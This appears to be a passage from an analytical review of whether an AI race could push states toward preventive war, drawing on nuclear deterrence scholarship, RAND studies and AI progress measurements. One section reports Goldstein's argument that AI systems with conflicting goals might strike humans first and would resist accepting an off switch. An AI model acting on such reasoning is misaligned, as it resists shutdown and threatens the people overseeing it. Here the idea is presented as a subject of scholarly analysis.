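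AI had become much quicker at finding good results, but the quality of its final results was still improving at the same rate as before. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's final score with the experts', ignoring how much computing the model used, and found that the ratio had doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

If one country is six months behind another and both follow these trends, the leader would be four times as efficient by the first measure, but its final results would be only about a third better by the second. The gap would stay at six months as long as both countries improved at the same pace. To open a lead that its rival could not close, the leader would have to improve faster, perhaps by using its best systems for research before the rival had anything similar. TasteVal does not measure whether this is happening.

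The tasks were also easier to check than much real research, since each had a clear score that took little time to compute. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could have been due to chance. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas and found that many combined or adapted known methods, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so this is not evidence that people were more original, but it leaves open whether the trend could continue if further progress required new ideas.

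Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, assuming that it held in the leading laboratories. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that improvements in research judgment alone would make progress faster and faster rose from 51% to 88%. They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

In a second model, by Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress could probably sustain itself if AI did all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, it could do so only under more optimistic assumptions about the value of better researchers. A lead could therefore grow rapidly for a short period, but this may depend on automating nearly all of the research.

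Evidence from inside the companies also shows that research has sped up but still depends on people. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday by a person. But people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI expects the overall pace to be limited by the tasks that are hardest to automate, and perhaps by a shortage of computing power. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

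Between August and October 2026, the independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, mainly because AI helped human researchers. AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to design its successor without people does not exist yet and may never come, but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

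Together, this evidence makes rapid progress more plausible than it was when Katzke and Futerman wrote in 2024, but it is much weaker evidence that one country could leave the other behind within months.

### Faster research and military power

None of these studies measures military power. An AI system can finish a machine-learning experiment in hours, but to disable another country's nuclear forces, a state would have to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, build weapons that could destroy nearly all of them, and trust that the plan would work the first time. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues stress that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. A superintelligent system might speed up these steps too, but tests of research on a single chip can't show by how much.

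Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because better software can be used at once. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have cyber capabilities that the company's safety policy classes as "critical". That evidence makes sudden gains in hacking more credible. But an attacker could break into many computers and still be far from disabling every weapon that a nuclear state could use to retaliate.

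The measurements could still affect the risk of war by changing what governments believe. OpenAI published its figures partly so that the public could follow progress towards AI that improves itself, and foreign governments can read them too. If Rendall and colleagues are right that a visible intelligence explosion would make an attack more likely, such figures could alarm or reassure a rival, depending on how fast they show progress to be.

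### When AI itself is the rising power

The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that people and AI systems could face the same commitment problem. He considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can plan strategically and have goals that conflict with human goals. More data and computing power would make them steadily stronger, and they might gain new abilities suddenly or begin to improve themselves. People could not rely on a deal with AI systems that would soon be strong enough to break it, so they might attack early. The AI systems, expecting this, might attack first.

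Compromise would also be difficult because the two sides would be bargaining over power itself. AI systems would become stronger if people let them improve themselves a little, and weaker if the systems accepted an off switch. Goldstein suggests limiting increases in AI capabilities, which people can do because they build the systems. He does not apply the argument to AI far stronger than people, because such AI could win with so little loss that it would not need to bargain. His case also requires the systems to act together on a large scale. He thinks they could do so without a government of their own, but the argument about two states does not need this further assumption.

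### The premises that critics attack

Critics object most often to the claim that superintelligence would be decisive. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear state. If he is right, the state that lost the race could still deter an invasion.

Others doubt that the leader could get far enough ahead. Rivals might steal its models or copy its methods, and gradual progress would give them time to do so. A government might also never notice a sudden shift. Another reader told Delaney that even superintelligence would look mostly like a harmless commercial product, and that its military uses would spread slowly and, at first, unseen.

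The claim that no promise could survive is also open to dispute. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) accepts that the United States would struggle to reassure a rival that was confident America would become dominant and had hostile intentions. But the paper considers an unsure rival more realistic, and partial reassurance might be enough to keep such a rival from attacking. A rival might also expect the winner to treat it tolerably, and decide that a poor peace was better than risking nuclear war.

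Leaders who feared domination would still need to know when to strike. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's AI would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to launch one. Even if superintelligence would not be decisive, leaders might attack because they wrongly believed it would be. But they would also have to believe that an attack could work, that it would come in time, and that the other side would not respond with nuclear weapons.

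## The view that AI will not overturn nuclear deterrence

A country that lost an AI race would not be at the winner's mercy if it could still destroy the winner's cities with nuclear weapons. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that it could. He considers AI systems from today's to superintelligence and concludes that none is likely to let one nuclear state safely conquer another. Other critics doubt that any country would stay ahead long enough to gain a military advantage, because leads in AI have usually lasted months and new weapons take years to build.

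### What nuclear weapons changed

Fearon starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a state can use nuclear weapons against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Even a state that is losing a war keeps this option, as long as some of its weapons survive and can reach their targets.

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Without nuclear weapons, such a state would need a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a great power. Fearon argues that North Korea no longer needs one because it has nuclear weapons, and that America, with thousands more warheads, has not even been able to make the Kim government stop its nuclear program. The example suggests that a huge economic lead, which AI might also produce, does not by itself let one state conquer another. It is an imperfect test of nuclear deterrence, though, because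 North Korea's conventional missiles also threaten nearby Seoul.

Fearon compares intense conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, and those between nuclear states to auctions. A stronger wrestler can throw a weaker one even if he cares less about winning. In a nuclear crisis, states in effect bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a better-armed rival. For example, a government might accept a 20% risk of nuclear war to stay in power, while its rival would accept only 2% to overthrow it. Better drones and a larger economy would not make the rival willing to match that 20% risk.

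If nuclear deterrence holds, the bargaining model implies that the loser of an AI race would keep a share of what is in dispute much larger than its chance of winning a war, because a war would do the winner so much damage. The loser would also risk nuclear retaliation if it attacked the winner's data centers.

Nuclear weapons protect a state's vital interests better than its marginal ones. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks AI could bring similar gains against states without nuclear weapons, or in territory that a nuclear state does not consider vital. Better targeting might help China destroy American forces in the western Pacific at the start of a war over Taiwan. He guesses that AI would usually favor the defender, since attackers have to cross open ground. Even so, an AI race could shift power in disputes that matter greatly to both countries.

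### Finding and destroying every weapon

To escape retaliation, a state would need either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defense. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines at sea, truck-mounted missile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of warheads at nearly the same time. Fearon stresses that thousands of steps would have to go right and that nobody could rehearse them against the real target. He doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success.

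To destroy a whole arsenal, an attacker would need to be almost certain of destroying each weapon. Suppose a rival has 100 weapons, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. It would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Even if the figure for each weapon were 99.9%, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one survived. The attacker would also need to know whether the true figure was 99% or 99.9%.

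Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reached a similar conclusion in a *Foreign Affairs* article, which they explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They consider submarines the hardest weapons to find. Radar is almost useless underwater, only low-frequency sound travels far, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine sonar with magnetic sensors, satellite images of wakes and reports from underwater drones. But a defender could mislead the search by broadcasting recordings of submarines, and a single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

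AI seems better suited to finding missile launchers on trucks. The United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can study, and machine learning is good at finding patterns in such data. Even an approximate location would help, because an attacker could bombard the surrounding area with nuclear weapons, and a smaller area would take fewer warheads to cover. But defenders could hang nets over roads, build decoy trucks or drive the real ones faster without needing AI as good as the attacker's.

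An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. The American system for controlling nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, and some countries have command bunkers 700 meters underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leaders had been killed.

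Winter-Levy and Lalwani think hacking is the most plausible way for AI to weaken these systems, and also the hardest to assess. An attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking war. Fearon adds that disabling communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. Defenders could also disconnect their nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use random codes kept on paper.

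### Whether any computer could make sense of the data

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). A disarming strike would depend on sensor fusion, or combining signals from many sensors into one accurate picture. Geist argues that this may be computationally intractable, meaning that no computer, however powerful, could do it in time.

Lin (2025) gives two reasons in a review of the book. First, the data may be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. Analysts need a theory of which reports to ignore, and more data of the same doubtful quality cannot supply one. Second, each new sensor rules out some false pictures of the battlefield but also adds to the work of fitting the data together. The computing needed can grow faster than anyone can add computers, so the answer may come too late for a commander who has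 only minutes.

Lin notes two limits to this result. It holds for the worst possible battlefield, and real ones may be easier. A computer can also often find a nearly optimal answer with much less work. An approximate location might be enough for bombarding the area around a truck, but an approximate count of submarines would not be enough if it missed one. The defender would try to make the problem as hard as possible, and could test decoys against its own weapons in ways the attacker could not.

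Winter-Levy thinks the technical problems are very hard but, unlike Geist, does not claim that they are unsolvable. Fearon's conclusion does not require them to be unsolvable, because an attacker that could solve them in principle might still be unable to tell whether it had done so.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

A near-perfect missile defense would let a state attack without first finding every enemy nuclear weapon. The defense would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within about 30 minutes. The other side could also use decoys, which are often much cheaper than interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

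AI might produce better interceptors and tell warheads from decoys more reliably. But attackers could use hypersonic missiles, or weapons that travel partway around the Earth in orbit, and vary their paths at random.

States can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could reach a distant coastal city. A state that no longer trusted its missiles might hide small nuclear bombs in its rival's territory in advance. Fearon asks why smugglers who can bring in large amounts of drugs could not also bring in nuclear devices. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. AI might catch many such attempts, but Fearon doesn't see how anyone could be confident that it had caught all of them without something like mind control over nearly everyone involved.

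### If AI made weapons much cheaper

Most of these arguments assume that the defender can afford to respond. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike has been infeasible because of its cost rather than because of physical limits. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the country building interceptors will run out of money first. But if AI did most of the design and engineering, the country with the best AI might build interceptors for $100,000 each while its rival still paid $1 million for each missile.

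The leading country could then afford radar satellites to look for submarine wakes and mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks might reduce a disarming strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands and weaken the taboo against such a strike.

Pimpale's figures do not fully support the argument. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but the interceptor in his example becomes a hundred times cheaper. After a tenfold cut, it would cost as much as the missile, and the attacker's decoys would still be cheap. He also looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by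 a factor of two or three, so a tenfold cut would also need large savings in manufacturing. He expects some manufacturing savings, especially in defense, where paperwork and security clearances add to the price.

The argument is still harder to dismiss than claims about unknown wonder weapons, because it relies on technologies that governments already understand. Timing also matters, because rivals would see the satellites going up and would have years to respond before the system was complete. Pimpale expects them to build more weapons, put those weapons on higher alert, and perhaps sabotage the leader's AI projects while they still could.

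### How long leads in AI have lasted

Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on how quickly a country can turn better AI into a military advantage and how quickly its rivals can adapt. A country with a short lead in AI has little time to gain that advantage.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the top American model scored only 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one, as Caixin Global reported in *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance Report Finds* (2026). A small difference in scores can still represent several months of work.

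In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Companies choose which results to publish, but Kimi K3 also came third in an independent ranking, behind only those two models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A country that fell behind could therefore use models nearly as good as the leader's without stealing them.

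These figures make it hard to believe that the United States could use its present lead to disarm China. Building a network of satellites or a missile shield would take far longer than seven months, and China would have similar AI well before the work was done.

The comparison is a weaker guide to an intelligence explosion, when seven months might bring as much progress as several years do now. It also leaves out any stronger models that companies have not released. And a military lead can outlast the technical lead behind it if a rival responds slowly. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviets were slow to make them quieter. But as Winter-Levy points out, the navy never tracked them well enough to make a disarming strike possible.

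### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

A short lead might matter most in hacking. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted it to selected organizations because it said the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. Under a program called Project Glasswing, these organizations were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

The British government's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AI systems were already quickly getting better at hacking.

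Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. It was unclear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws in practice, because reports of new flaws had risen sharply under Project Glasswing, but so had spending on the search. Skeptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, though Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview well ahead in writing exploits.

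Seven months ahead of the trend means that the ability arrived about seven months earlier than past progress suggested, not that every rival needed seven months to catch up. By June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards.

The case supports the view that leads are real but short-lived. It also shows that the leader can use an offensive ability to fix weaknesses before others exploit them. But Project Glasswing dealt with ordinary software, and a government trying to disable a rival's nuclear forces would keep the flaws it found secret.

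### Threats that nobody has thought of

Fearon's list of countermeasures covers only attacks that people can already imagine. He objects that if people can assume AI has whatever powers they like, policymakers have nothing left to discuss. He calls such reasoning "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. On that assumption, the only sensible policy would be to destroy every advanced AI project in the world at once. Racing to build such a system first would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with it.

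He therefore looks for limits that would hold for any intelligence. AI cannot break the laws of physics, and it cannot predict where an attack will come from if a general decides by flipping a coin in private. Production and training would still depend on thousands of decisions by people who may disagree.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Before modern medicine, few people could have imagined a virus, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They add that people wondering whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

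This reply is a better reason to doubt Fearon's overall confidence than to doubt his particular arguments. The gorilla comparison gives no reason to think that any given attack would work, and a first strike would still be hard to test, whatever method the attacker used. But answering the known threats doesn't rule out unknown ones, and Fearon has no answer to AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. His case is therefore much stronger for the AI systems of the next few years than for superintelligence.

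The winner might also never give its rival a good moment to retaliate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an analysis on an online forum, considers a leading state that weakens its rival in small steps, none of them worth a nuclear war, or uses AI to persuade the rival's leaders not to respond. It also concludes that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. In Fearon's auction, the victim of small steps would have to bid high over something minor or accept the loss. Nuclear states have always faced this problem, but an AI system that could tell exactly how much a rival would tolerate could make it worse.

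### Weaker deterrence and mistaken beliefs

Deterrence can also weaken without failing completely. Many scholars think it makes little difference whether a first strike destroys half or 90% of a rival's weapons, because the remainder would still devastate the attacker. American policy, however, has long favored damage limitation, which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible even if some survive. On this view, losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If AI improved the odds of limiting damage in this way, a government might make bolder threats and its rival might take them more seriously.

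Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more effective against today's forces. He expects the other side to respond by making its weapons harder to destroy, and thinks a planned attack in the meantime is unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues share this concern and say that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch their weapons.

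Some ways of protecting nuclear forces create new dangers. A state might let lower-ranking officers launch weapons in case an attack cut off its leaders, or it might drive its launchers faster and communicate with them less. Winter-Levy warns that each of these steps makes an accident more likely. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, also expect states to take serious risks to preserve their ability to retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the less a state trusts its second strike, the more willing it may be to use AI in its nuclear systems in dangerous ways.

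None of this requires AI to have overturned deterrence, since, as Mueller warns, the fear of a disarming strike may be enough. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps worries most about the years before AGI arrives, when governments may badly misjudge one another. She suggests that faster and more open progress could be safer than a long period of uncertainty.

Some kinds of progress would be almost impossible for a rival to see. China could see new American satellites or missile shields, but it could not photograph a much better system for analyzing the intelligence that the United States already collects. China would not know whether its launchers were still safe, and American officials could not easily prove that they were. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think such hidden, sudden advances could create dangerous periods when one side improves faster than the other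 can adapt. They advise governments to check their nuclear systems for flaws that AI could exploit, and to be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon that their country must build first.

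## The view that leaders would rarely strike even if they feared the shift

A government could believe that a rival's AI threatened it and still decide that attacking would make matters worse. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for the research institute RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think most governments would. They grant for the sake of argument that AGI, which they define to include AI that matches or exceeds people, would radically change the balance of power. They then ask whether it would tempt states to go to war to secure its advantages for themselves or deny them to a rival.

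They work through three scenarios in which the pressure to act early might lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state that already has a monopoly on AGI is more likely to start a war to keep it than a state without AGI is to start one to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly.

Burdette and Demelash posted the paper in May 2025 and later revised it as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The conclusions stayed the same, but the new abstract compares the two motives for preventive attack rather than preventive war. An attack can be a single raid that never becomes a war, so the low estimate for war does not mean that states would leave each other's AI projects alone.

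### What a leader would have to weigh

The revised study's framework has four variables: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the framework at length in the newsletter *Import AI 430*.

An expected shift is most alarming if it is large, quick and hard to reverse. How alarming AGI would be therefore depends largely on how fast it would spread through a country's economy and armed forces. If it spread slowly, a state that was behind could hope to catch up before the leader had turned its lead into military power. That state would have no such hope if AI could improve itself and transform an army within months. Slow spread would help mainly by making the total shift smaller, which is consistent with Krainin's result that long,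 slow shifts can also cause war.

An attack would also have to have a lasting effect. Missiles could wreck a data center, but the researchers would still know how to train the model, and copies of it might survive elsewhere. An attack would be more promising if developing AGI depended on a few enormous data centers that the rival could not quickly replace. The study therefore recommends spreading data centers out, protecting them physically and building spare capacity.

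A preventive strike could have consequences ranging from lost trade and diplomatic isolation to retaliation and nuclear war. The expense and the risks depend partly on the method, since a computer virus is cheaper and less provocative than a missile.

The fourth variable explains why states do not fear every rising power. Britain would lose relative power if the United States built AGI, but it would be very unlikely to bomb American data centers, because it does not expect the United States to invade it or make intolerable demands. In the study, this variable covers such demands as well as armed conflict, which fits Fearon's point that a declining state may fear the terms of a future peace more than a future war.

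The main reason to expect preventive attacks to be rare is that several conditions have to hold at once. According to the study, such attacks are most likely when a state expects a large shift in power to leave it exposed to a hostile rival and also believes that force is a worthwhile way to avoid this. A leader might expect a huge shift but hold back because an attack looked hopeless, or have an easy target but see no reason to attack it.

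### Wanting to attack and deciding to attack

Karl Mueller, another RAND researcher, makes a related argument in his chapter of the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues. For the AI race to cause more wars, he writes, national leaders would have to become more interested in using force, out of insecurity, overconfidence, hatred or confusion, and then decide that force was a good idea given its likely consequences. Mueller thinks that discussions of AI and war often concentrate on the motive and neglect the decision. Wars between states have been rare, especially in the past 80 years, even though hostility between them has always been common.

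American AI development is hard to cripple because it is large and spread among many companies and sites. Mueller expects that crippling it with physical attacks would take more than a few low-casualty strikes. A larger attack is harder to keep limited, which is a problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument. Their argument relies on an attack large enough to erase the American lead but limited enough to avoid nuclear retaliation.

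Dispersal offers only partial protection, though, because a few sites might matter much more than the rest. Mueller himself warns against single points of failure, and notes that protecting most weak points may achieve little if the attacker can choose one of the others. An attacker could also target power supplies, chip factories, the models themselves or the people who build them.

Fear of retaliation would also discourage a strike. A threat to hit only the attacker's own AI projects might not be enough, because a state that was losing the race could gladly accept an exchange in which it lost less than its rival, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. The threat would have to include greater harm, which both countries already have the forces to inflict. Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation should discourage a large missile attack. But some sabotage must be too minor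 to bring a nuclear response, and neither side can be sure in advance where that limit is.

China's leaders might also not want to stop American progress. Mueller suggests that they could prefer a "fast follower" strategy, in which they let the United States reach AGI first, copy what they can and put the technology to better use. Spying would be more useful to that strategy than bombing. They might also doubt that the US government could control and use an AGI owned by a private company.

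The narrow gap between American and Chinese models makes this strategy plausible today. It would look much worse if the leader could use AGI to pull away before anyone copied it, or if American companies became good at keeping out spies. The strategy is therefore a better reason to expect restraint now than during an intelligence explosion.

Mueller also assumes that AGI will not appear before the 2030s, and that countries will then need more than a few years to integrate it into their economies and armed forces. The first assumption looks weaker now than when he wrote, given OpenAI's 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. The second matters more to his argument, because if armed forces adopt AGI slowly, a rival's breakthrough would leave time for responses other than an immediate attack.

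He accepts that deterrence can fail. He blames the major wars that do occur largely on clever leaders who had good information and still decided badly. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, with disastrous results, and he thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI could plausibly feel the same desperation.

According to RAND's summary of their 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues considered six ways AI might lead to war, including preventive war, and judged all of them unlikely to trigger a major war directly. They argued that leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, that nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and that institutions and human oversight limit the risk further. Since the same small group of researchers wrote most of this work, the agreement between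 the papers adds little support beyond the arguments themselves.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple rule shows how these considerations might combine. Like Delaney's, it compares the risk of domination with the risk of nuclear war, but it also puts a number on how bad each would be. Let q be the chance that a rival will dominate the state if it does nothing, and s the chance that a strike would prevent this. L is the loss from being dominated. Let e be the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war, and N the loss from such a war. The state should strike only if:

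q·s·L > e·N

The left side is the loss the strike is expected to prevent, and the right side is the expected loss from nuclear war. As a hypothetical example, if L is 100 and N is 150, nuclear war is 50% worse than domination. If a strike carries a 5% risk of nuclear war, the right side is then 7.5.

Suppose one leader doubts that AI will be decisive, and puts the chance of domination at 10% and the chance that a strike would work at 30%. The left side is then 3, so this leader does not strike. A second leader dislikes nuclear war just as much and sees the same risk of causing it, but puts the chance of domination at 90% and the chance that a strike would work at 60%. The left side is then 54, and the strike looks clearly worthwhile. The first leader would accept a nuclear risk of at most 2%, while the second would accept up to 36%.

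In this example, fear of domination matters more than confidence in the strike. If the first leader thought a strike had a 60% chance of working, the left side would rise only to 6, which is still too little. If the leader instead put the chance of domination at 90%, the left side would rise to 27.

| Hypothetical case | q | s | e | q·s·L | e·N | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader doubts that AI will be decisive | 10% | 30% | 5% | 3 | 7.5 | No |
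| Leader expects domination | 90% | 60% | 5% | 54 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Leader expects domination, but the rival has dispersed its data centers | 90% | 30% | 25% | 27 | 37.5 | No |
| Leader doubts that AI will be decisive, but can use secret sabotage | 10% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.3 | Yes |

If dispersing data centers only made a strike less likely to work, the chance of success would have to fall to about 8% to deter the frightened leader, assuming the nuclear risk stayed at 5%. Dispersal is more effective if it also forces the attacker to hit many more targets, which makes nuclear war more likely. In the table, the leader holds back when the chance of success halves and the nuclear risk rises to 25%.

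The doubtful leader would not strike openly but might try secret sabotage. It would probably fail, but the leader would have so little to lose that it might seem worth trying. Mueller likewise argues that even a tiny chance of success may not put off an attacker that has little to lose by trying. An attacker that expects to stay hidden is also hard to deter by threatening retaliation. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may not do much damage, but small conflicts can grow. Twenty-five operations that each carried a 0.2% risk of nuclear war would together be about as dangerous as one open strike with a 5% risk.

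The rule leaves out several things that would matter to a real government. A strike would harm the attacker even without nuclear war, and may only delay the rival's project. It might also make a previously tolerant rival hostile. But waiting could also risk nuclear war if the two states were likely to fight later anyway. Each of these could change a close decision, but few would outweigh the difference between a 10% and a 90% chance of domination.

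### Why a state with a monopoly might attack

If a state had the world's only AGI and its rivals were about to build their own, it would be the strongest state in the world, but its relative power would be about to decline. Its chance of winning a war might never be as high again. A commentary from LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, describes how such a state could use its AGI to perfect hypersonic missiles and pilot millions of combat drones, and might then launch a war of conquest before its rivals had AGI of their own.

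In the two-period bargaining model, a monopolist might attack when a weaker state would not. Suppose a monopolist's chance of winning a war will fall from 90% to 50% once its rival catches up. In a separate race, a trailing state's chance will fall from 50% to 10% once its rival gets AGI. Each loses 40 percentage points, and war costs each side 0.1.

The monopolist expects 1.7 from a war now (twice 0.9, minus 0.1) and at most 1.6 from a credible peace (1 plus 0.5 plus 0.1), so it attacks. The state that is behind expects only 0.9 from a war now and as much as 1.2 from peace, so it does not attack. Both face the same decline, but the monopolist is much more likely to win the war that would prevent it.

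This difference disappears for very patient states. In Powell's version of the model, where war destroys a fixed share of the prize, either state would fight only if war destroyed less than about 29% of it. The monopolist could still be more willing to attack if it expected AGI to limit the damage, for example by disabling the other side's missiles. A state that attacked to prevent a monopoly would face nuclear forces that nobody had yet learned to disable. It would also have to guess what its rival's unfinished system could do, while a monopolist could test its own system.

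If Fearon is right that AGI would not overcome nuclear deterrence, a monopolist that attacked would face retaliation too, and much of this difference would vanish. Moreover, when the United States alone had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. The stakes may also differ, since a monopolist that waited would lose its superiority but keep its AGI, while a state that let its rival win might lose its independence. Governments may accept more risk to avoid subjugation than to stay on top, which would make an attack by the weaker side more likely than we would expect from the numbers.

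How long a monopoly would last affects which side has more reason to attack. If it would be permanent, the winner could wait safely, and the state that was behind would have the strongest motive to act before its rival gained the monopoly. If it would be large but short, the winner would have more reason to attack before its advantage ended. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that the winner of the race to AGI would keep its monopoly almost forever. It stresses the danger that each side will rush out an unsafe system to beat the other.

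Past leads in AI have usually lasted months, which suggests that a monopoly on AGI would be short. The leader would have a reason to hurry but very little time to turn AGI into usable weapons. It might therefore find it easier to sabotage its rival's AI projects than to start a war of conquest.

These motives can also reinforce each other. If China expected the United States, as soon as it had AGI, to attack Chinese AI projects, China would have more to fear from an American lead and therefore more reason to strike first. In the illustrative calculation, a leader who thinks a strike has a 30% chance of working would attack once the chance of domination rose above 25%.

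The monopoly finding suggests a possible American attack as well as a Chinese one, since the United States currently leads and might be the first to have a monopoly to defend. It also means that the danger could continue even if one country reached AGI without an attack.

### When restraint depends on what leaders believe

Mueller sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. The revised study by Burdette and Demelash similarly finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and think those changes will be fast and lasting. A critic can therefore object that leaders would hold back only as long as they did not fear the shift in power.

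The objection is strong, because a change in beliefs alone can turn restraint into a decision to strike. According to the study, leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they expected AGI to leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. But they would also have to believe that an attack could prevent this without causing a general war that was just as bad. Doubts about the attack might hold back even a leader who was certain that AI would be decisive. The claim that leaders would rarely strike is much better supported for those who are unsure whether AI would be decisive than for those who are convinced it would be.

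Leaders could also be convinced but wrong. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, states often hold mistaken beliefs about the advantage of moving first in a war.

People who warn governments about powerful AI therefore face what Clark describes as a trap. They can fully inform leaders about what the technology might do, or mostly keep quiet and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. Most people would find it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, he writes, but the study shows that informing them has risks too. A warning meant to win support for safety rules might also persuade a general that a rival's data centers are a mortal threat.

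Jim Mitre of RAND gave such a warning in March 2025, when he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). His example was a cyberattack that would leave the victim unable to launch one in return. Mitre also co-wrote the *Bulletin* article that judged AI unlikely to trigger a major war. The two positions are consistent, because he told the senators only what might happen, but an official in Beijing could easily come to treat that possibility as a prediction.

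Beliefs of this kind do seem to affect the advice that officials would get. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. The participants disagreed about what to do partly because they disagreed about what AGI was and how much time they had. But an aggressive response need not mean an attack, and people in an exercise do not bear the consequences of their advice.

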